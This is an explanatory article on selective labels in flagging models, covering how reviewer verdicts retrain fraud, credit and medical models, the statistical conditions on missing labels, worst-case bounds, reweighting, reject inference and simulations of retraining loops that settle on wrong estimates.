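# Selective labels and feedback loops when reviewer decisions retrain a flagging model

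## How a flagging model gets its labels

Banks, insurers, online shops, social networks and benefit agencies handle far more cases than their staff can examine. Many of them use a flagging model, which scores every case and selects some for review, investigation, blocking or refusal. To tell bad cases from good ones, the model needs labels, which are recorded outcomes of past cases. Most labels come from the organisation's earlier decisions. An insurer learns whether a claim was fraudulent by investigating it, and it investigates the claims its current model scored highest. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan by granting it, and it lends to people its current model scored as safe.

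Selective labels are labels that exist only for cases an earlier decision selected. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, define the problem by that dependence on a prior decision, which leaves outcomes for only a non-random part of the population. A model trained on these labels has no data on the outcomes of cases that nobody selected. The problem also affects evaluation because, as D'Amour (2025) observed in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

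### One turn of the loop

In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) draw on their experience at the travel site Booking.com to describe the daily work of an anti-fraud department. When a customer makes a purchase or opens an account, the model turns the record of that event into a score, roughly the probability of fraud. A decision system combines the score with rules that investigators have written by hand, then lets the event through, asks for more verification, sends the event to an investigator, or blocks it.

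Only cases that score above a threshold get checked. When people do the checking, the size of the team can determine the threshold. If the team has time for 200 reviews a month, the threshold falls just below the 200th highest score. According to Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, insurers commonly work this way, always investigating the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those with the lowest.

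The investigator examines the case and records a verdict. Verdicts can be wrong, as when an investigator misses well-hidden fraud, but it is simplest to assume at first that they are all correct. The verdict is added to the training data, the firm trains a new model on that data, and the new model selects the next cases. This cycle is the retraining loop. Tax and colleagues note that e-commerce firms have the computing power to retrain every day, and they have a reason to because fraudsters keep changing their methods.

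Firms also have evidence that reviewers' labels help. *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) compared several fraud models with and without human annotations. Adding the annotations raised average recall, the share of all fraudulent cases that a model flags, by 6.81% on one dataset and by 4.31% on another, built from fraud on the review site Yelp. The researchers could measure recall because they had a label for every test case they counted. A working fraud team has labels only for the cases it reviewed, so it cannot compute recall from those cases alone.

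A team that reviews only flagged cases can compute precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad. Precision also affects managers most directly, since investigators have limited hours and false alarms wear them out. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a team that judged its deployed model by precision and the volume of alerts. Over five months, investigators reviewed 173 alerts from the new model and found 23 true cases of abuse, a precision of about 13%. In the same period, they reviewed 1,925 alerts from the older hand-written rules and found 71 true cases, or just under 4%. The model did better than the rules on both measures.

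Of the 23 cases the model found in that comparison, 19 had escaped the rules' queue of high and critical alerts. Reviews of that queue could not have revealed those 19, which were found because a second system selected cases differently. Neither count includes abuse that both systems missed.

A blind spot is a kind of case that a model scores wrongly and that nobody selects for review, so it never gets a label that would correct the score. Feedback can create blind spots as well as preserve them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how companies' security teams handle large volumes of alerts, describes loops in which the alerts that analysts dismiss help tune the rules that suppress later alerts. The survey found that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to use this feedback without opening blind spots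 that attackers could control.

Some labels, called outside labels here, reach the organisation without the model selecting the case. For example, a card issuer reports a fraudulent payment, a customer complains, or a user appeals against a removed post. These labels are the most natural way for an organisation to learn what it missed, but they can be slow to arrive. Tax and colleagues put the delay at days to weeks for a notice from outside, compared with minutes to days for an investigation. Outside labels also cover some kinds of cases better than others. A cardholder notices a strange charge, while someone who has collected on a false insurance claim has good reason to keep quiet.

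### What becomes of the unchecked cases

At the end of a month, the organisation has verdicts on a few hundred cases and none on many thousands more. Before retraining the model, somebody must decide what to do with the cases without verdicts.

The cautious choice is to leave unlabelled cases out of training. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe what the model then estimates. X stands for the recorded facts of a case, Y for the true outcome, and D for the decision, with D = 1 if the decision lets the outcome be seen. The organisation wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a bad outcome given the facts. A model trained on the labelled cases instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same probability among only the cases that somebody selected.

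The data come from the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, which takes over 15,000 calls a year and where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The records covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. They showed whether authorities placed a child outside the home within 730 days, but only for referrals that a worker had passed on for investigation. A model trained on those referrals can estimate how often a report ends in placement given that an experienced worker found it worrying. If the model is applied to every incoming call, it must extrapolate to the calls that workers confidently screened out. Its estimates hold for all calls only under conditions on the missing data that an organisation often cannot check.

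The other choice is to label every unchecked case as good. This is common in medicine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) cites several studies that counted patients without a laboratory test as healthy. The paper writes the recorded label as ỹ = y·t, where y is the truth (1 for sick, 0 for healthy) and t is 1 for a tested patient and 0 for an untested one. An untested sick patient is therefore recorded as 0, the same as a healthy one. If doctors test one group less often than another, a model trained on these records will tend to underestimate that group's risk.

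Audit data have the same flaw. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats a zero as "no confirmed fraud", which covers honest cases, frauds that no auditor checked, and frauds that an auditor checked but missed. If a case has true fraud probability p and a share η of all frauds goes unrecorded, the chance of seeing a recorded fraud is (1 − η)p. With η at 30%, every case looks 30% less risky than it is. That would do little harm to a ranking, since all the scores shrink by the same proportion. But the formula holds only if η is the same for every fraud, and a flagging model picks cases by their features, so it misses some kinds of fraud far more often than others. Labeling unchecked cases as honest then trains the model on wrong examples of those kinds, in addition to leaving it without correct ones.

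### Investigation and refusal

In the examples so far, mostly flagged cases have had their outcomes revealed, because flagging a fraud claim, a tax return or a post leads to an investigation. Reviewers clear the false alarms, and the next model can learn from those decisions. A fraud that the model missed is approved along with the honest cases, so no reviewer ever corrects its low score.

Lending works the other way round, because a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. It loses money on wrong acceptances and can learn from them, but its wrong refusals continue to be treated as correct. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, warn that a model trained this way can keep undersampling the applicants it misjudges, and that even continual feedback may never correct it. Universities have the same problem, as *Monotone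 Individual Fairness* (2024) points out, since they can follow the results only of students they admitted.

| | Investigation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | Insurance claims, audits, reported posts | Loan applications, blocked payments |
| Outcome comes to light for | Flagged cases | Cases let through |
| New labels correct | False alarms | Wrong acceptances |
| Error that persists | Missed bad cases | Wrongly refused good cases |
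| Figure that can stay good | Precision of reviews | Default or fraud rate among accepted cases |

Investigation and refusal also differ in who bears the persistent error. When flagged cases are investigated, the organisation loses money to frauds it misses, or leaves a harmful post up. When flagged applicants are refused, the error first harms the creditworthy people who are turned away. The lender also loses the profit it would have made from them, but its accounts don't show that loss. It could wrongly refuse a growing number of good borrowers while its default rate stayed as low as ever.

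A single firm can have both patterns at once. At an online shop, investigators give a verdict on the payments sent to them. A payment that the system blocks automatically gets no verdict, and no card issuer will later report it as fraud, because it never went through. Tax and colleagues argue that such a payment is only suspected fraud and should not be labelled as fraud. If the firm labelled it that way, the model would be trained on its own predictions. Tax and colleagues mention a common remedy, which is to approve a control group of transactions whatever their scores, knowingly letting some fraud through.

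Papers differ on which outcome they call "positive". Revelas and colleagues use Y = 1 for fraud, and *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019) uses y = 1 for default, so "positive" is the bad outcome in both. For Jiang and colleagues, a positive prediction in lending is an approval. A "false negative" is therefore a missed fraudster in the Revelas paper but a wrongly refused applicant in the Jiang paper, and a reader who applies a result from one to the other without converting the terms will get it backwards.

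The second usage makes some sense, because computer scientists studying one-sided feedback call a prediction positive when acting on it reveals the label, whether the action is an approval or an audit. Helmbold and colleagues coined the older name for this problem, "apple tasting", because a taster finds out about an apple only by biting into it. In these terms, investigation and refusal are the same mathematical problem with the roles of good and bad exchanged. A theorem about loans can therefore often be applied to audits, although the costs and the people who bear them are less likely to match.

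### A worked example

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and has enough staff to review 200 of them. Each month, 100 claims are fraud of a familiar kind, A, and another 100 are fraud of a new kind, B, which resembles nothing in the training data. In this example, reviewers always reach the right verdict.

The first model flags 200 claims, among them 80 frauds of kind A and none of kind B. Precision is 80/200, or 40%. True recall is also 40%, because there are 200 frauds in total. The insurer then retrains the model on the reviewers' verdicts. With more examples of A and of honest claims that resemble A, the new model catches 95 of the 100 A frauds, but still no B frauds. Retraining therefore improves both precision and recall, from 40% to 47.5%.

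Then B grows to 300 claims a month.

| | A frauds | B frauds | A flagged | B flagged | Precision | True recall | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 120 |
| After retraining | 100 | 100 | 95 | 0 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 105 |
| After B grows | 100 | 300 | 95 | 0 | 47.5% | about 24% | 305 |

Precision stays the same because the 200 reviewed claims look just as they did before, but true recall falls to 95/400. The insurer now misses nearly three times as many frauds as it did after retraining, and it cannot see this in its reviewed data. Recall calculated from those data would be even more misleading. It would be 100% in all three rows, because the model flagged every fraud in the data.

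B grows because fraudsters tend to repeat attacks that succeed and drop those that fail, as Tax and colleagues describe. A blind spot therefore attracts more fraud.

The zero in the "B flagged" column is a stronger assumption. The first model wrongly flags 120 of the 9,800 honest claims, about 1.2%. If B frauds scored like honest claims, the model would flag the same fraction of them, roughly one a month at the start and three a month after B has grown. An alert investigator might notice a pattern in three odd cases, but they would have little effect in a training set with 95 frauds of kind A. For the model to flag no B frauds at all, their claims must look *safer* than ordinary honest ones, which a fraudster who has studied what insurers look for may manage. The example is therefore an extreme case, and we would need evidence to know how close real systems come to it.

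### Where the idea comes from

Medical researchers and economists were both writing about the problem by the 1970s. A definitive medical test such as a biopsy is invasive, so doctors mostly give it to patients whose first test looked abnormal. A study that uses only the biopsied patients will therefore misjudge the first test's accuracy. Begg and Greenes analysed this "verification bias" in 1983 and proposed a correction. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes their review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias and the researchers had not recognised it.

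Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have a normal scan, and 40 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (the medical word for recall) of 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans (two thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (one eighth). The corrected sensitivity is therefore about 67 of 117, or 57%.

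The corrected sensitivity depends on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, it would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. The insurer with 200 reviews cannot make this correction because it checks no unflagged claims and so has no results to scale up.

The problem still occurs in medicine. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients. Among patients who had not had the examination, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious heart events over the next 30 days. The figures are not directly comparable because they measure the prediction of different outcomes, but a score below 0.5 means that the models tended to rank higher-risk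 patients below lower-risk ones.

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman 1977, a working paper published in *Econometrica* in 1979) considers what happens when analysts estimate the wages women could earn from the wages of women who have jobs. Having children may affect whether a woman works but not what an employer would pay her, yet in data on working women alone it can still appear to affect pay. Heckman showed that the missing outcomes act like a variable left out of the equation. He corrected for this by estimating each person's chance of entering the sample, deriving a correction term from it, and adding that term to the equation. In its simple form, the method assumes that the unmeasured influences on selection and on the outcome follow a joint normal distribution. The same problem can arise in flagging, where a feature that affects which cases are selected can appear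 to affect fraud.

Lenders developed reject inference to try to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. Mancisidor and colleagues list studies from 1993 onwards. The first used 75 accepted and 12 rejected applications, and one from 2017 used 56,626 accepted and 563,215 rejected. An early technique gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. If applicants of some type have an 80% chance of refusal, each one who got a loan counts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times. This works only if the accepted applicants are typical of their type, but a loan officer who approved them while refusing most similar applicants presumably had reasons.

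The name "selective labels" dates from 2017, when Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues published *The Selective Labels Problem*. They wanted to know whether a model could predict better than judges deciding on bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Judges also act on factors missing from the data, which the paper calls unobservables, so released and detained defendants may differ even when their files look identical. The team proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency among decision-makers, and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

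Credit researchers soon recognised that selective labels resemble a problem in their own field, reject inference. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) draws this analogy and uses outside labels for refused mortgage applicants. Over 90% of the applicants in its sample had at least one other loan, so the study could check whether a refused applicant fell behind on another debt within 24 months.

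## What can be inferred when only selected cases are checked

The insurer in the worked example has verdicts on 200 of its 10,000 claims. What it can infer from them about the other 9,800 depends on how it chose the 200. Statisticians distinguish three conditions. As before, X is the recorded facts of a case, Y = 1 means a bad outcome such as fraud, and D = 1 means that somebody selected and labelled the case.

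### Three conditions on missing labels

Labels are *missing completely at random* if selection has nothing to do with the case:

P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1)

An insurer meets this condition if it chooses the 200 claims it reviews at random. The fraud rate among those claims is then an unbiased estimate of the rate among all claims. But if the true rate is 2%, random selection would find about four frauds, compared with the 80 that the flagging model finds, so the insurer has a reason not to choose all its reviews this way.

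Labels are *missing at random* given the recorded features if, among cases with the same recorded facts, selection is unrelated to the outcome:

P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X)

The name is confusing because selection can be very uneven. Suppose the insurer reviews one in four claims above €5,000 and one in a hundred below, chosen at random within each group. Large claims are then heavily overrepresented among reviewed claims, but a reviewed large claim is no more likely to be fraudulent than an unreviewed large claim. Much research on selective labels assumes this condition. For example, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) relies on it to compare the fairness of models that predict about equally well.

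Labels are *missing not at random* if selection depends on the outcome even among cases with the same recorded facts:

P(D = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(D = 1 | X)

This usually happens because somebody acted on information missing from the data. An investigator phones a claimant, hears an evasive answer and opens a case, but nobody records the evasiveness. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, call such information "soft information" and give interviews, free text, documents and unlogged history as examples. Fraud is then more common among reviewed claims than among unreviewed claims with identical records, so a model trained on the reviewed claims will overestimate the risk of the unreviewed ones.

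An organisation can't tell from its labelled cases whether labels are missing at random or not at random, because the difference depends on outcomes it never saw. It may know from how it selects cases, though. If a flagging model alone selects them, using only recorded facts, then X completely determines D and the labels are missing at random. But the usual corrections also need overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of selection, and the kinds of case this model doesn't flag have none.

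### Bounds that need no assumptions

The overall fraud rate is a weighted average of the rates among reviewed and unreviewed claims:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(Y = 1 | D = 0) × P(D = 0)

The insurer knows every term on the right except P(Y = 1 | D = 0), the fraud rate among unreviewed claims, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Reviewed claims make up 2% of the total and 40% of them are fraud, so they contribute 0.8 percentage points to the overall fraud rate. Unreviewed claims contribute between 0 and 98 points, so the overall rate lies between 0.8% and 98.8%. The true rate in the example is 2%. The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of worst-case bound starting in the late 1980s.

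The width of the range equals the share of claims that nobody reviewed. Another year of reviews chosen in the same way would make the 40% figure more precise but leave the range 98 points wide. The insurer found 80 frauds out of a total between 80 and 9,880, so its recall is between 0.8% and 100%.

The upper end of the range for the fraud rate is implausible. But any narrower range depends on an assumption about the unreviewed claims, and readers need to know what that assumption is.

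The same ambiguity affects the choice between two models. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) imagines a population in which a quarter of the cases have labels, half of them good and half bad. One model predicts "good" for every case and another predicts "bad", so each is wrong on half of the labelled cases. If all the unlabelled cases are good, the first model is wrong on 12.5% of the whole population and the second on 87.5%. If they are all bad, the figures are reversed. The records are identical either way, so no analysis of them can establish which model is better.

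Sometimes, however, one model makes fewer errors than another whatever the hidden outcomes are. To find such cases, Liu and colleagues fill in every missing label with the current model's prediction, which makes that model perfect on the hidden cases. If a challenger still makes fewer errors overall, it would do so under any other set of hidden outcomes.

Suppose a challenger model and the current model disagree about 150 reviewed cases and 40 unreviewed ones. The challenger is right on 100 of the 150, so it makes 50 fewer errors than the current model on the reviewed cases. Even if it is wrong on all 40 unreviewed cases, it makes 10 fewer errors overall. If the models disagreed about 60 unreviewed cases, either one could have fewer errors overall.

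Liu and colleagues apply this idea to models judged on their accuracy for each of two groups and on the gap between the groups in how often the model decides against (or for) them. Either they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, without widening the gap, under every set of hidden outcomes, or there is some set of hidden outcomes under which no model could improve on the current one without doing worse on at least one of these measures. This could matter in discrimination law, where a court may ask whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The results are theoretical so far, and they assume that every kind of case includes some labelled examples of both outcomes. An insurer that reviews only the top 200 claims does not meet that assumption, and if its new model were very different from the old one, the two would disagree mostly about claims nobody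 has reviewed.

### Reweighting and the problem of a fixed threshold

If labels are missing at random and there is overlap, the insurer can do much better than the worst-case bounds. Write π(X) for the probability that a case with recorded facts X gets selected. Inverse-probability weighting, the technique that counted some borrowers five times in the reject inference example, counts each labelled case 1/π(X) times. The weighted average is right on average because

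E[D × Y / π(X) | X] = π(X) × P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) / π(X) = P(Y = 1 | X)

The selection probability cancels. The last step uses the missing-at-random condition, and the division requires π(X) to be above zero.

Suppose the insurer replaces its fixed threshold with a weighted lottery. Each of the 400 highest-scoring claims has a 26% chance of review, and each of the other 9,600 has a 1% chance. This still takes about 200 reviews a month, 104 from the top group and 96 from the rest. If the top group contains all 100 frauds of the familiar kind A and the rest contain all 100 of the new kind B, reviewers will find about 26 of kind A and one of kind B. The raw fraud rate among reviewed claims is 27/200, or 13.5%. Dividing the number of frauds found in each group by that group's chance of review gives 26/0.26 + 1/0.01 = 200 frauds, which is the correct total.

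The estimate is correct on average but varies widely from month to month. The estimated total is 100 if reviewers find no B frauds, which has a probability of a little over a third, and 300 if they find two. The insurer also catches about 27 frauds, while the threshold would have caught 80. But over a year it would learn that B exists and roughly how common it is.

With the fixed threshold, π(X) is 1 for the top 200 claims and 0 for the rest. Every reviewed claim gets a weight of 1, and the weighted total is 80 frauds, or 0.8% of all claims. This equals the lower worst-case bound because the calculation in effect counts every unreviewed claim as honest. As with the biopsy correction, the insurer has no results from below the threshold to scale up.

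An analyst may not notice this problem, because a standard statistical model of selection produces smooth probabilities and may assign a small positive chance of review to claims that had none. The weights then look usable, but for claims below the threshold they come only from the model's formula.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap tends to fail under human selection too, even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. People select cases by predicting the same outcome that the model is supposed to learn. When a case looks so clearly safe (or, in bail decisions, so clearly dangerous) that every expert would make the same choice, nobody sees the outcome. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Reweighting the data on released defendants cannot show how such people would behave if released. Overlap is more plausible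 where decision-makers disagree, and some methods use differences in their strictness.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts where they agree. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If the predicted chance of selection is below a small cut-off, 5% in their experiments, they add the case to the training data with the experts' implied verdict as its label. They then use inverse-probability weights on the rest. This is sound if experts who agree are usually right, but it copies any mistake they share. It makes much less sense when a flagging model did the selecting, because a model that consistently ignores B frauds gives no evidence that those claims are honest.

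### Missing overlap at LendingClub

The records of LendingClub, an American online lender, contain an unusually clear case of missing overlap. Mansouri assembled 390,644 applications from 2012, of which the lender rejected 337,277. The other 53,367 became loans with known outcomes, and 8,644 of those ended in default. The lender's minimum credit score that year was 660. None of the 180,903 applications with scores below 660 led to a loan, nor did any of the 23,097 that lacked a standard score. More than half of the applicants therefore had no comparable borrower with a known outcome.

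Mansouri's method is meant for situations between missing at random and no assumptions at all. It assumes that the odds of a bad outcome among hidden cases are at most Γ (gamma) times, and at least 1/Γ times, the odds among labelled cases with the same recorded facts. If the labelled cases of some kind have a bad-outcome rate p, the rate among hidden ones lies between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

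Setting Γ to 1 is equivalent to assuming that labels are missing at random. If 10% of reviewed claims of some kind are fraudulent and Γ is 3, between 3.6% and 25% of the unreviewed claims of that kind are fraudulent. The analyst has to choose Γ from knowledge of the field or from a separate sample of unreviewed cases. The formula doesn't help with blind spots, because if the fraud rate among reviewed cases of some kind is zero, it gives zero for the unreviewed ones too, however large Γ is.

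The method bounds a model's tail risk, here the average loss on the worst-predicted 5% or 10% of cases. Loss is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a confident wrong prediction has a loss of nearly 1. A user can certify that a model's tail risk is below some limit if the whole certified range lies below it, and that one model has a lower tail risk than another if their ranges don't touch. More data narrow the range but don't reduce the part of its width that comes from hidden outcomes. In simulations with Γ at 2, raising the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the average width from 0.614 to 0.147, while the part from hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

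These certificates require overlap, so they do not cover all LendingClub applicants. For the full group, Mansouri instead estimates losses by extending a model of issued loans to everyone who applied. On issued loans alone, the model that gave defaults double weight in training was the best of three, with a tail loss of 0.661 against 0.795 and 0.801 for the others. In the extrapolated estimates for all applicants, with Γ at 1, it was the worst, at 0.813 against 0.733 and 0.805. This reversal is a good reason to distrust the ranking on issued loans, but it does not establish the new ranking, which relies on predictions for people unlike any borrower in the data. Tail loss is also an odd measure for choosing a model, since predicting a 50% chance of default for everyone gives a tail loss of 0.25, lower than that of all three models.

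A second experiment gives stronger evidence because Mansouri knew the true outcomes. Mansouri took the issued loans, hid about 55% of the outcomes, with defaults more likely to be hidden, and repeated this 20 times. The true Γ was 3. This gave 120 comparisons between pairs of models, 60 for each of the two definitions of the tail. An analyst who assumed outcomes were missing at random would have declared a winner in all 120 and been wrong in 16. With Γ set correctly, the method identified a winner in 37 comparisons, all correctly, and left 83 unsettled, including all 60 on the worst 10% of cases.

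Mansouri also used these loans to test which hidden outcomes would be most worth recovering. The method ranks hidden cases by how uncertain the outcome is under the chosen Γ and how much knowing it would change the tail loss. With the model and the cut-off for large losses held fixed, recovering the top 16% of cases removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for the same number of cases chosen at random and 9% for those least likely to have had a label. An insurer could act on such a ranking by investigating the claims, but a lender can't observe repayment on a loan it refused.

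### When selection depends on the outcome

If labels are missing not at random, the analyst can try to estimate how strongly selection depended on the outcome and then correct for it. A common approach uses a *shadow variable*, a recorded feature that helps predict the outcome but did not affect selection, given the outcome and the other features. If the feature is distributed differently among accepted applicants than among all applicants with otherwise similar records, selection must have depended on the outcome. The size of the difference indicates how well the lender picked out good risks in ways the data do not record.

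A 2013 study applied this approach to 9,780 applications for consumer credit at a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The study used one of the 13 characteristics in the bank's scorecard, the number of months at the current address, as its shadow variable. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026), an author of the original study, reproduced its results almost exactly from the same data before testing them.

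The number of months at an address had seemed a good shadow variable because it had no visible effect on acceptance. But it had almost no relation to default either. Its strength as a predictor was 0.33, on a scale where econometricians usually ask for at least 10. The original estimate implied that a good risk's odds of acceptance were 939 times those of a bad risk with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's reanalysis gives a 95% range for that ratio from about 1.6 to 630,000. The bank's staff could have added very little to the recorded facts, or they could have told good risks from bad almost perfectly, so the data do not identify the correction the study set out to make. Even this range is approximate, since Bücker has not established that the method behind it reaches 95% coverage when the shadow variable is so weak.

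Weighting was also unreliable, because the bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers who applied but only 6.5% of new ones. Under the simpler assumption that outcomes were missing at random, one accepted applicant would have had a weight of 307, and the 4,000 accepted applicants together would have provided about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Leaving out new customers reduces the largest weight to 50, but it also removes 3,872 of the applicants the bank most needed to learn about.

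None of the 13 characteristics was a better shadow variable. Only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, and it strongly influenced acceptance. Bücker proves that this is expected when a lender selects by a score built to predict the same outcome. The score uses any feature that helps to predict default, so that feature also influences acceptance, and it ignores only features that add nothing to the prediction. The proof also covers any other selector whose chance of picking a case depends only on such a score and always rises or always falls as the score increases, such as a fraud team that draws claims by a lottery weighted by score. It does not cover investigators who also act on their own judgement of a case. Even for a selector that the proof covers, a feature could predict the outcome without influencing selection if the score could not represent the feature's effect.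 For example, a scorecard made of straight-line effects can miss a risk that is high at both ends of a scale and low in the middle.

Bücker then asked what the bank could still conclude if the departure from missing at random were limited. The test covered nine scorecard effects that looked statistically significant among accepted existing customers. Three lost their significance even with no departure, because the analysis now covered all existing customers who applied, not just those accepted. Next, Bücker allowed a good risk to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same records. The only effect that then kept a clear direction was that people in the lowest credit bureau class are worse risks.

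### What extra assumptions buy

Sometimes an organisation knows facts about the whole population that its own labels can't provide. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, use two such facts in medicine, where doctors decide whom to test. The first is the overall rate of a disease, which public health researchers have often estimated separately. The second, which they call the expertise constraint, is that certain features affect who gets tested only through disease risk. Height, for instance, may be related to cancer risk, but a doctor who already knows the risk has no further reason to consider height.

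Their model divides each patient's risk into a part explained by recorded features and an unobserved part, and assumes that testing becomes more likely as risk rises. One version of it is equivalent to Heckman's correction. They applied the model to 54,746 British women under 45, of whom 51% had a mammogram within ten years. About 3% of the tested women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Without more information, the weighted average from earlier only places the overall rate between 1.5% and 50.5%. National statistics suggested an overall rate of 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women.

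The constraint also changed the estimated relationship between age and cancer risk. Without it, estimated risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts a good deal of medical evidence. Screening invitations for British women normally start at age 50, so those who have a mammogram much earlier tend to have a particular reason for concern. The unconstrained model applied the age pattern in this unusual group to all women. Fixing the overall rate at 2% prevented the model from assigning cancer to many untested young women, and estimated risk then rose with age as expected.

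The researchers could partly check the result against later diagnoses. Among untested women who returned for a follow-up visit, 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of estimated risk developed cancer, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. This is encouraging, although women who return may differ from those who don't.

For the insurer, an overall fraud rate of 2% would imply 200 frauds a month, 120 of which it missed, but would not identify those claims. Fraud teams are less likely than doctors to have a trustworthy overall rate, because there is no fraud equivalent of a cancer registry. Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one quantity in the model, such as the overall rate, makes the other estimates at least as precise on average, but if the fixed value is false, those estimates may be precise and wrong.

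### When extrapolation is sound

Practitioners reasonably object that models routinely predict outcomes for unfamiliar cases, and that risk usually changes gradually. If the fraud rate falls steadily from 60% among the highest-scoring claims to 20% just above the threshold, a jump to 90% just below it would be surprising.

The insurer can make that intuition explicit by assuming that the fraud rate never rises as the score falls. The rate below the threshold is then at most 20%, and the overall rate is at most 0.8% + 0.98 × 20%, or 20.4%, compared with 98.8% without the assumption. But the assumption fails where the model has a blind spot. If all 100 B frauds were among the 250 lowest-scoring claims, 40% of those claims would be fraudulent, twice the rate at the threshold.

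De-Arteaga and colleagues compared extrapolation with expert judgement in the child welfare data described earlier. They trained one model on placements, using only investigated referrals, and another on the call workers' decisions. The placement model gave fairly low risks to the referrals that workers would almost certainly have screened out. This agreement doesn't show that the model and the workers were both right, because nobody knows what the county would have found if it had investigated those referrals.

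The researchers then altered the data so that workers screened out every referral except those with more than a 90% predicted chance of investigation, and were always right to do so. In this version, the placement model failed to recognise that the screened-out referrals were low-risk. Tests on the labelled cases did not reveal its poor performance until the researchers added the confident screen-outs to the test data, with the experts' verdicts as labels.

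The altered data differ from the real data mainly in how narrow the labelled group is, and the mammogram study failed in a similar way when it used an unusual group to represent everybody. Extrapolation is therefore most trustworthy for cases that resemble the labelled ones and score within a few points of them. It also requires that the recorded facts capture what drove the selection, and that the same causes produce bad outcomes on both sides of the threshold. An insurer can reasonably estimate how many A frauds scored just too low for review. It has no such basis for estimating B frauds, because they work differently and what it has learned about A may not apply. To test an extrapolation, the organisation needs outcomes from beyond the threshold, which is why the most informative tests of reject inference come from lenders that approved some applicants at random.

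## Mathematical models of repeated retraining

Methods based on weights and bounds treat one batch of labelled cases as fixed, but in a retraining loop each batch depends on the model trained on earlier batches. To find out whether further rounds correct an early error or preserve it, researchers have studied loops simple enough to analyse exactly.

### Always investigating the likeliest fraud

In the model of Revelas and colleagues, every insurance claim has two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, which range from 0 to 1. The chance of fraud follows a logit model, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

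P(Y = 1 | x₁, x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)))

The true weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are both 1. The insurer starts with estimates of 2 and 1, treats both as uncertain, and revises them by Bayes' rule after each investigation.

Suppose the insurer always investigates the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Both estimated weights are positive, so this is always a claim with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The true chance of fraud for such a claim is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. After enough investigations the insurer knows this figure well, and therefore that θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. But investigating more claims of the same kind can't show whether the weights are 1 and 1 or, for example, 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2.

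Revelas and colleagues simulated 1,000 investigations in a row and repeated the simulation 50 times. The estimates settled on wrong values. The starting estimates determine which ones, because the data correct the sum of the weights and leave the difference between them alone. The insurer began with a difference of 1, so its estimates should end near 1.5 and 0.5. They give these predictions:

| Claim (x₁, x₂) | True chance of fraud | Predicted chance |
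|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 0) | 73% | 82% |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 62% |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |

The model's predictions are correct for the only kind of claim the insurer investigates, so comparing them with the verdicts would show no errors.

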